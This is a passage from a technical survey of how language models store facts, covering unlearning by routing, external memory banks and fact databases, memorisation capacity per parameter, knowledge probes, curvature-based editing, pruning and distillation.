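To suppress an article, Ghosal and colleagues activated the neurons of the most similar article in place of its own. They compared the result with a model retrained without the article. The suppressed model lost the facts that the retrained model lacked, and kept those that the retrained model could infer from other articles. Two gradient-based unlearning methods damaged facts in related articles about as quickly as facts in the target.

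They also trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, with a separate set of neurons for the books. With those neurons off, fine-tuning took about as long to restore the model's knowledge of the books as to teach them to a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps. The design did not measurably reduce performance on four general tests, averaging 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

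### Parameters fetched as needed

Removable parts can also let a model run with less fast memory, because a device only has to load the knowledge it is using. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Apple that keeps a small "anchor" model always loaded and a much larger memory bank in slower storage.

They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad clusters by meaning, divided each cluster into 16, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each cluster can have its own block of parameters. For a new document or question, the system finds the closest cluster at each level, which takes at most 64 comparisons, and fetches one block per level. If the blocks at level $l$ have $s_l$ parameters, the sizes are

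$$\text{fetched} = \sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \qquad\qquad \text{bank} = \sum_{l=1}^{4} 16^l s_l$$

An anchor model with 160 million parameters fetched another 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion. The published settings imply that about 14 million of these came from one of the 16 broadest blocks, 3.4 million from one of 256 narrower blocks, and 0.9 million from one of 4,096 that were narrower still. The finest level had no blocks in this version. The fetched parameters act as extra neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Since only documents on similar topics update a block, it can retain rare facts that a shared network would overwrite.

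Fetching about 10% extra parameters raised the 160-million-parameter model's average score on knowledge-heavy tests from 34.1% to 40.3%, close to the 40.9% of an ordinary 410-million-parameter model. For a fairer comparison, Pouransari and colleagues fetched about 240 million parameters, bringing the total in use to 400 million. This version scored 44.5%, 3.6 percentage points above the ordinary model.

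The benefit is largest for rare facts. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the chemical elements that the training text mentioned least often. With 10% extra parameters from the bank, its accuracy rose to 83%. However, pretraining the 160-million-parameter anchor with its bank took up to 1.7 times as much compute as pretraining the anchor alone.

DeepSeek's Engram (2026) also puts a memory lookup inside the network, to increase how much the model can store. *Co-LMLM* groups it with memories that nobody can directly read or edit.

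### Facts kept outside the network

Limited-memory language models store facts as readable text in an external database and learn to look them up. Zhao and colleagues' original design, Rel-LMLM, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and the model writes out a query to find it. *Co-LMLM* instead stores facts as short pieces of ordinary text and uses one of the model's hidden states as the query.

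Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in a small set of documents and wrote a question for each. Smaller models learned from these examples and annotated the rest of the corpus. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou", a special marker comes before "Ouagadougou", and the paired question asks for the country's capital. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t\notin M}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) + \lambda L_{\text{match}}$$

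where $M$ contains the tokens of the marked facts and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The model still learns to predict the marker, but it gets no reward for predicting "Ouagadougou". This takes away the incentive to memorise facts that ordinary pretraining creates.

The second term teaches it to find them. For a batch of $B$ facts, let $f_i$ be the hidden state at the marker before fact $i$, and let $q_i$ be the hidden state at the end of its question. Let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity of $f_i$ and $q_k$ (their dot product), divided by a constant $\tau$. One half of the term is

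$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(\log\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{ik}} - s_{ii}\Big)$$

This half is small when each $f_i$ is much more similar to its own question than to the others. $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The other half matches questions to facts in the same way, and $L_{\text{match}}$ is the average of the two.

After training, the hidden state at every marker in the corpus becomes a key in the database, with the marked text as its value. When the model generates a marker, the system finds the closest key and inserts its text, and the model continues from there. The Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries.

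The following percentages are for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. PopQA has questions about obscure people and things, SimpleQA has deliberately difficult questions, and T-REx has factual sentences to complete. FactScore is the share of correct claims in generated biographies.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
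| Rel-LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookup off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

The ordinary model had no database, so much of the gain comes from access to one. The claim that a version trained on more web text beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA, with a score of 21.7%, needs the same caution, because SimpleQA is meant to test recall from memory and Co-LMLM looked the answers up. Most of that version's mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and rarely from misusing the right one.

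### What deletion guarantees

Deleting a database entry removes it completely. On TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, a statistical test couldn't distinguish Co-LMLM after deletion from a model that had never learned the forgotten examples, and Co-LMLM's general usefulness didn't fall. But the database contains a separate entry for each marked passage, so a fact that appears in fifty articles may have fifty entries, and the developer has to find them all to remove the fact.

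The model's weights also still contain some facts. With lookup off, Co-LMLM completed 27.4% of the T-REx sentences and scored almost as well on PopQA as the ordinary model. Some of these answers may be guesses, but the model can learn facts that the annotators miss, and it can still learn from a marked fact when that fact is context for the words that follow. Rathi and Radford's loss masking has the same weakness.

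Apple's memory bank gives a weaker guarantee. A developer can delete the block for a narrow topic, but the broader blocks and the anchor may have trained on the same documents. Rare facts tend to end up in the narrow blocks, which retain them better, but the anchor can learn them too. Pouransari and colleagues describe their results on blocking memories as preliminary.

Gradient masking lets a developer delete parameters from the model file, so any remaining knowledge must be in the permanent parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' strict version, labelled text never updates the permanent parameters. GRAM lets labelled text update them half the time and relies on absorption to keep the leakage small, so a developer has to test the model to confirm that it is. The frozen model with adapters has the same guarantee as filtering, because its shared parameters never train on text with a sensitive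 label.

Ghosal and colleagues' design is better suited to closed weights. Switching off an article's neurons leaves them in the file, and anyone with the file and the code could use the article's title to switch them on again. The developer could permanently set the neurons to zero, but each pooled neuron is shared by 1.25% of the articles, or about 75,000. One deletion would affect other articles only slightly, but about 55 deletions would remove half the pool.

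### Delay, storage and scale

Gradient masking needs no lookup, and a model trained with it is no slower than an ordinary one. GRAM's four modules add almost 200 million parameters to the 800-million-parameter model, or about 0.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An active module increases the computation in the feed-forward blocks by up to 10%.

Apple's 4.6-billion-parameter bank takes up about 9 gigabytes, but each fetch moves only 36 megabytes. A drive that reads one gigabyte per second would need about 0.04 seconds for each fetch. The system fetches blocks once per document or question rather than for every token. A mixture-of-experts model can't easily leave its unused parameters in slow storage, because the next token may need different ones.

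Co-LMLM has to search its database for each fact, and every lookup adds one generation step and lengthens the context by the retrieved text. Rel-LMLM is slower because it has to write out its query first. Storage is the larger drawback. The compressed keys for the Wikipedia database would need about 58 gigabytes at one byte per code, compared with 0.7 gigabytes for the model's weights. A larger database with 2.2 billion entries would need about 211 gigabytes, even with stronger compression.

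| Design | Largest model tested | Removable part |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing | 0.7 billion parameters | 80 neurons in each of eight layers |
| Selective masking | 254 million | 64 neurons and one attention head per layer |
| GRAM | 5 billion | One module per subject |
| Neurons for individual documents | 1 billion | 100 pooled neurons per layer for each article |
| Hierarchical memories | 1.4 billion, plus fetched parameters | A bank of up to 21 billion parameters |
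| Co-LMLM | 360 million | Up to 2.2 billion database entries |

Instruction tuning and refusal training could weaken the separation, because they update the model after its knowledge has been sorted into different parts. Roland and colleagues don't know how either would affect GRAM, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their design. Fine-tuning Co-LMLM changes the hidden states used as queries, so they may no longer match the keys in a database built before fine-tuning.

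## How much space facts take in a model

Moving facts out of a network makes a much smaller model possible only if those facts took up a large share of its parameters. In experiments with artificial data, language models stored at most about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Real models probably store far less usable factual information than that, largely because their training text repeats most facts too rarely.

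### Two bits per parameter

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities carries $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. Nobody knows the probabilities behind real facts, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and drew their attributes at random. Each person had one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers, which gives

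$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

They wrote short biographies from these attributes, varying the wording, and trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people. To measure what a network had stored, they counted the loss only on the names and attributes and ignored the filler around them. For $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the bits stored per parameter are

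$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible attribute combinations, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the losses per person on the name and on the attributes. Dividing the losses by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. A network gets credit for all 47.6 bits per person if it predicts every attribute perfectly ($p_2 = 0$) and for none if it guesses at random ($p_2 = \ln S_0$).

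When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After fine-tuning, the networks could also answer questions about the people, so they had stored the facts in a usable form and not just as memorised sentences.

### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed meaning altogether. They trained networks of up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token therefore carries 11 bits and every string 704, and there is no pattern to learn. For $n$ strings, the amount memorised is

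$$M = 704\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained network gives to string $i$. The second term is negative, and its size is the number of bits someone would still need to write the strings down with the network's help. As they trained on larger sets of strings, $M$ rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the network's capacity. It averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit ones, and they quote about 3.6 as the overall figure. Doubling the precision therefore added only 9%.

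Morris and colleagues describe their estimate as slightly larger than the earlier one but don't examine the difference closely. Part of the difference probably arises because the networks trained on biographies also had to learn English sentences and to connect a name with its facts across many wordings, and the formula counts neither. Training length may matter too. About 36,000 random strings fill a network with 6.9 million parameters, and the published settings would expose it to each one more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted, however, that training beyond 1,000 exposures would raise their own figure.

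The measured capacity can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. No single capacity applies to every kind of data. For facts that a model can use in an answer, 2 bits per parameter is the more relevant estimate.

### How many facts fit

Suppose a fact takes 50 bits, about as much as all the attributes of one invented person. A model with one billion parameters could store 2 billion bits at the higher rate, or 40 million such facts, and one with 70 billion parameters could store 2.8 billion facts. The other rows below apply the losses that Allen-Zhu and Li measured under worse conditions. They trained no network larger than about half a billion parameters, so the last column in particular is an extrapolation.

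| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts in 1 billion parameters | Facts in 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk text | 2 | 40 million | 2.8 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk text | 1 | 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, seven junk tokens per useful one | about 0.8 | 15 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, then 4-bit quantisation | 0.7 | 14 million | 1 billion |
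| 100 exposures, seven junk tokens per useful one | 0.05 | 1 million | 70 million |

The last row is probably the closest to how a web-trained model stores an uncommon fact. Junk text reduces capacity by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of about 2.6 for facts seen 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting a special token in front of all the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page. The network learned by itself which text to store. Better data can therefore partly make up for having fewer parameters.

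These conditions also apply to the paper's best-known claim, that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The claim assumes that every fact appears 1,000 times in training, and it relies on a guess that the two sources contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 0.05 bits per parameter, a model would need 280 billion parameters to store 14 billion bits.

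Real models also train on far more text than they could memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained one of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at about 7 terabytes. Even if that text were compressed losslessly to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about half a percent of it. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to predict new text better. One explanation is that a full network has to save space by storing what passages have in common.

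The number of facts a model can store depends on all its parameters, including those it rarely uses. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture-of-experts network that used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters.

### Recall fails before use of the prompt

In 2023, Jin and colleagues gave the first clear statement, for models of practical size, that recall needs more parameters than using the prompt does. Other researchers noticed at about the same time that pruning hurts knowledge-heavy tasks. The contribution of Jin and colleagues was to arrange tasks by how much help the prompt gives, and to find how many weights they could delete before accuracy fell by 5% in relative terms:

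| Task | What the prompt supplies | Weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No evidence | 30% |
| WebQuestions | No evidence | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | A passage containing the answer | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with evidence | A passage containing the answer | 60% |
| DissentQA | A passage containing a made-up answer | 70% |
| Linear classification | Examples that follow a numerical rule | 60% |

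The middle rows mix the two abilities, because a model can answer from memory even when it has a passage to read. DissentQA separates them by counting only the passage's made-up answer as correct. A model with a damaged memory might do better on this test because it remembers less that contradicts the passage, so the 70% figure could overstate its reading ability. The classification task doesn't have this problem, and the models still did well on it with 60% of their weights removed.

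The main results come from OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B. Smaller tests on a third family, Pythia, gave similar results. All are old models trained on little text by current standards. OPT-30B had about 5.5 training tokens per parameter and LLaMA-13B had 77, compared with nearly 1,900 for Meta's later model with 8 billion parameters. A network trained for longer probably has less unused capacity, so deleting 30% of its weights might remove more facts. The order in which abilities fail is therefore more likely to hold for newer models than the exact percentages.

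### Testing facts across model sizes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compares models of very different sizes and ages by testing their knowledge of facts. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, released the paper in April 2026 and later revised it. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year someone founded a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

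The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Li set the tiers with six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the second tier, for example, if a model with 7.6 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 0.5 billion doesn't. Questions in the fifth tier need a model with a trillion parameters, and those in the seventh defeated all six landmarks. A model's score $A$ is its average accuracy over the tiers. For 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted

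$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + c$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points, and doubling the parameters adds about 5. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Some of this relationship is built in, since Li selected questions that larger landmarks answer and smaller ones don't. But only five of the 93 models were landmarks, and the relationship also held for the rest.

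Li then added each model's release date to the equation, using 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rise is not statistically significant, but a real improvement is still possible. At the upper end of the interval, the size needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months.

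### How reliable the probes are

The revised paper's estimates of a model's size from its score have a wide margin of error. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so a model that scores like a typical one with 100 billion parameters could have from 31 to 320 billion. The worst errors exceed that factor. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scored like a model with 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion.

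Refusals are one cause, because the scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer and developers train some models to admit ignorance more readily. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%. Safety training can therefore make a model's memory look smaller on these probes than it is.

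An independent check by Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found more serious problems in the original version. Contrary to the paper's description, Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, which favoured small models that guessed a lot. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li's revision removes the penalty for wrong answers that had caused the negative scores, and gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion. These estimates vary too much to be useful as measurements of closed models' sizes.

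Li replied that coding agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, without review, and that releasing it had been premature. The result on release dates is much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC recalculated it with adjustments for developer and model family, without the landmarks, and with both scoring methods. The change stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero in every version.

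### The Densing Law

Many other benchmarks show small models improving quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this as capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N(S)}{N}$$

A model's density is $\hat N(S)/N$, where $N$ is its actual size, $S$ is its benchmark score, and $\hat N(S)$ is the size at which a standard reference model would reach the same score. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 4 billion has a density of 2. The reference curve was estimated from small models trained for the study, together with scores from larger public models.

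Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a later figure of 3.5 months, at which the size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 11 in a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral-7B's release, with 35% as many parameters. Xiao and colleagues noticed that models made by pruning or distillation usually had lower density than the originals.

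If facts followed the same law, scores on Li's questions should have risen by 1.29 points per month at fixed size, ten times what he found. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Of the five benchmarks behind the Densing Law, only MMLU is mainly about knowledge, while the others test logic, mathematics and programming. Li found the same contrast in scores that developers had published for open-weight models:

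| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Models | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions that need reasoning | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 30 | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 points |

Some of the rise in the first three rows may come from developers preparing their models for well-known tests, or from test questions leaking into training text. The SimpleQA result also comes from only ten models. The Densing Law has weaknesses too. It follows the best model at each date, while Li's equation follows the average. Sturb and LawrenceC suspect that the Densing Law's rate depends on the choice of reference models, and ask how much of the gain comes from developers using more compute to train small models.

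Li attributes the difference to the limits of compression. A better method can replace many worked examples of addition with one procedure. But if a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits to store, and a model can't work out the year by reasoning. He concludes that parameters devoted to procedures can become more efficient, while those devoted to facts can't.

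The second half of this conclusion goes too far. The 9 bits are the minimum information, and a network can pack information into its parameters more or less tightly. If web-trained models store uncommon facts at 0.05 bits per parameter, that is one-fortieth of the rate that Allen-Zhu and Li reached. Developers could in principle raise the rate in web-trained models by repeating rare facts more often or labelling useful text. The flat trend is evidence that they haven't raised it much since 2023, but it doesn't show that they can't.

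### Separating facts from reasoning in the weights

If a network kept facts and procedures in different places, a developer could remove the facts directly. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, looked for such a division in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a particular direction. Changing the weights in a direction that ruins a network's memory of one passage strongly affects that passage but almost no other text, so the direction looks nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a large sample. Directions that the network uses for many kinds of text remain noticeably curved in the average. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that removing the flattest directions should remove memorised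 text and leave general abilities in place.

They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded what went into each feed-forward weight matrix $W$ and how the loss responded to what came out. From this they calculated a set of input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and a set of output directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. The number

$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

gives the strength with which the matrix connects input direction $j$ to output direction $i$, and $\lambda_i\mu_j$ approximates the average curvature for that connection. They kept the connections with the highest curvature, set the rest to zero and rebuilt the matrix:

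$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where $S$ is the set of connections they kept. The new matrix is as large as the old one, so this edit removes content without reducing size.

Recitation was tested in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, by supplying 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether the model produced the next 48. The edit suppressed recitation without a list of passages to forget. A method that trains on such a list suppressed the listed passages about as well, but left much more of the other memorised text intact and raised perplexity more.

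The model also became worse at answering factual questions from memory. It could still answer them from a supplied passage, and it kept its logical reasoning ability, which improved on some tests. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with pruning, although the two methods choose what to remove in different ways.

Arithmetic got worse too, which doesn't fit a simple division between facts and procedures, because addition is a procedure that applies to numbers the model has never seen. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions that few other tasks use, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. As evidence, they found that the tasks that used the removed directions most were also harmed most by the edit. The edit therefore separates widely used mechanisms from rarely used ones, and some skills, like facts, depend on the rarely used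 ones.

This partly supports Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core, a small model that can reason but stores few facts. Recall and logical reasoning seem separable enough that a model could lose one and keep the other. But a model trimmed this way might need a calculator as well as a database, and it could lose other narrow skills that nobody tested. Merullo and colleagues studied one language model of one size, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

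### Which facts a small model loses

A small model first loses the facts that text states least often, even if their subjects are famous. For example, thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. Li compared questions about the names of things with questions about when they began. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. For obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%.

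The same rule should apply to dangerous knowledge, because networks store harmful facts in the same way as other facts. If a hazardous laboratory detail and the correct dose of a drug for a rare disease each appear in three papers, a small model is as unlikely to store one as the other.

A small model would also have room for the missing facts if someone added them later. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. If each paper contained 100 facts of 50 bits, the total would be about 122 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, those facts would fit into 61 million parameters, or 6% of a one-billion-parameter model. An attacker would have to repeat the papers many times to reach that rate.

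## Pruning, distilling and quantising a large model

A developer can also make a small model by compressing a large one. If the large model already exists, this takes far less training text than training a small model from scratch. But the developer has little control over which knowledge survives, so compression is a poor way to remove knowledge of a particular subject.

### Scoring and removing parts

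Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. Jin and colleagues deleted individual weights, which replaces them with zeros but leaves the matrices the same shape. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers, attention heads or feed-forward neurons, so the remaining matrices are smaller and ordinary hardware can process them faster.

At Nvidia, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, used structured pruning to make their Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters. They ran 1,024 samples of text through the model and scored each part by its activations. For neuron $i$ in a feed-forward layer, the score was

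$$F_i = \sqrt{\sum_b \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_{b,t}\cdot w_i|\Big)^2}$$

where $x_{b,t}$ is the layer's input at token $t$ of sample $b$, $T$ is the length of the sample and $w_i$ contains the neuron's incoming weights. A neuron whose activation is usually close to zero adds little to what later layers receive, so it gets a low score. They scored attention heads and the individual numbers in the hidden state in a similar way.

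One of their scores for a whole layer compares the hidden state $h_l$ that enters it with the hidden state $h_{l+1}$ that leaves it:

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(h_l, h_{l+1})\right]$$

One measure of a layer's importance is how much it changes the direction of the hidden state. Another is the perplexity of the model with that layer deleted.

A pruned network works badly until the developer retrains it. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the model to about half its size by making its layers narrower, then retrained it on 1.8 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text fell to 2.05, compared with 3.95 for a network of about the same size given the same training from random weights. Removing 16 of the 32 layers instead gave a loss of 2.16, even though this version kept more parameters, so the team kept every layer in the final models.

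### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Muralidharan and colleagues used distillation for the retraining, with the unpruned model as the teacher. In ordinary training, the target at each position is the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the loss at one position is

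$$L = -\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

where the sum covers every token $a$. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "She spread the butter on the", and the next word is "toast". The last two columns below give the target probability minus the student's probability, which is how strongly training pushes the student's raw score for that token up or down.

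| Next token | Teacher | Student | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| bread | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| paper | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Ordinary training pushes "bread" and "paper" down equally, because neither word came next. Distillation pushes "bread" up, because the teacher's probabilities indicate that it was also a sensible continuation. The student's distillation loss here is 0.97, but would be 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

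Muralidharan and colleagues got the best results by training on the teacher's probabilities alone and ignoring the actual next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple likewise found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that pure distillation did about as well as the best mixture of the two targets. The teacher's less likely tokens also matter, because accuracy dropped significantly when Muralidharan and colleagues kept only the 100 most likely tokens or fewer.

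### From 15 billion parameters to 4 billion

Muralidharan and colleagues chose the shape of the 8-billion-parameter Minitron model by retraining 15 candidates on 1.8 billion tokens each and picking the best. They retrained that one on 94 billion tokens, then pruned it again to about 4 billion parameters, using the original 15-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

The table compares the results with Nemotron-3 8B, an older Nvidia model trained from scratch. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the ending that fits an everyday description.

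| | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B | Nemotron-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| MMLU | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| GSM8K | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

Minitron 8B beat Nemotron-3 8B on all four tests with one fortieth of the training tokens, but this comparison flatters pruning. Minitron inherited weights that had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens, and Nemotron-3 belongs to an earlier generation. A fairer experiment gave several 4-billion-parameter models the same amount of compute:

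| How they made the model | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | 150 billion | 24.4 |
| Pruned from 15B, ordinary retraining | 150 billion | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B, distillation | 100 billion | 37.8 |
| Pruned from 8B, distillation | 100 billion | 42.5 |

Distillation used fewer tokens because running the teacher took some of the compute. Only the distilled models scored clearly above chance. The model trained from random weights scored only 26.2%, even after 400 billion tokens. These experiments started from a version of Nemotron-4 saved before its last stage of training, which used cleaner data. This probably explains why the released 4-billion-parameter model did better.

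The smallest model lost some abilities much faster than others. From 8 to 4 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell by only 5 points, but the GSM8K score fell by more than half. Pruning usually damages fact recall first, but these two tests also differ in format. MMLU offers four options to choose from, whereas GSM8K requires a model to work through several steps and write the answer. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* finds that the usual order holds only for short answers and that multi-step reasoning becomes more fragile under pruning.

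Some small models trained from scratch were much better at mathematics than Minitron 4B. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, roughly matched it on MMLU, with 57.5%, and scored 55% on GSM8K. MiniCPM, at the same size as Phi-2, scored 53.5% on MMLU and 53.8% on GSM8K. Muralidharan and colleagues call such models specialised and note that they score highly only on some tasks. A developer who cares about mathematics would still have done better to start with one of them.

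Pruning is most worthwhile for a developer who needs models of several sizes. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that training the 15-billion-parameter model and pruning it twice takes 1.8 times less compute than training all three separately. Most of the remaining compute goes into pretraining the largest model, which a developer who wants only the smallest would not otherwise need.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

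Busbridge and colleagues worked out when distillation beats direct training. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from random weights, unlike Minitron. Their formula for the student's loss on ordinary text has the form

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

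$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count and $D_S$ is the number of tokens used for distillation. The teacher's size and training text affect the result only through $L_T$. The factor $g$ depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached by direct training.

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises $g$, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, so a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, which reflects its training as well as its size.

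The compute for distillation is roughly

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

where $N_T$ is the teacher's size and $D_T$ is the number of tokens in its own training. The three terms are the costs of training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher.

Training a one-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens takes $6\times10^{20}$ operations, and running a 7-billion-parameter teacher on those tokens takes another $1.4\times10^{21}$. With the same total compute, the developer could train the student without a teacher on 333 billion tokens. If the developer also has to train the teacher on 140 billion tokens, the total compute would be enough to train the student without a teacher on 1.3 trillion tokens.

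Busbridge and colleagues' law implies that distillation is more efficient than direct training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size. Above that threshold, direct training matches distillation even if the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. If a developer trains a teacher to produce a single student, direct training always gives the lower loss.

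This supports compressing a large model that a company has already built to sell, or that someone else has released with open weights, but not building one just to get a single small model. The law predicts average loss, so we can't use it to tell whether a student would improve in other ways if a teacher rewrote or filtered its training text.

### Why some narrow skills need broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, constructed a task for which specialised data alone is not enough to train a specialised model. Each input is a string of ones and zeros, with 4 control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of four task bits. If one control bit is on, the network must output whether the number of ones in its set is odd or even. If all four are on, the network must do the same for the 16 task bits in the four sets combined.

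Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, mostly within the first 200 million. They trained another 40 only on the combined task, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The combined task made up a fifth of the mixture, so the second group trained on up to five times as many examples of it as the first.

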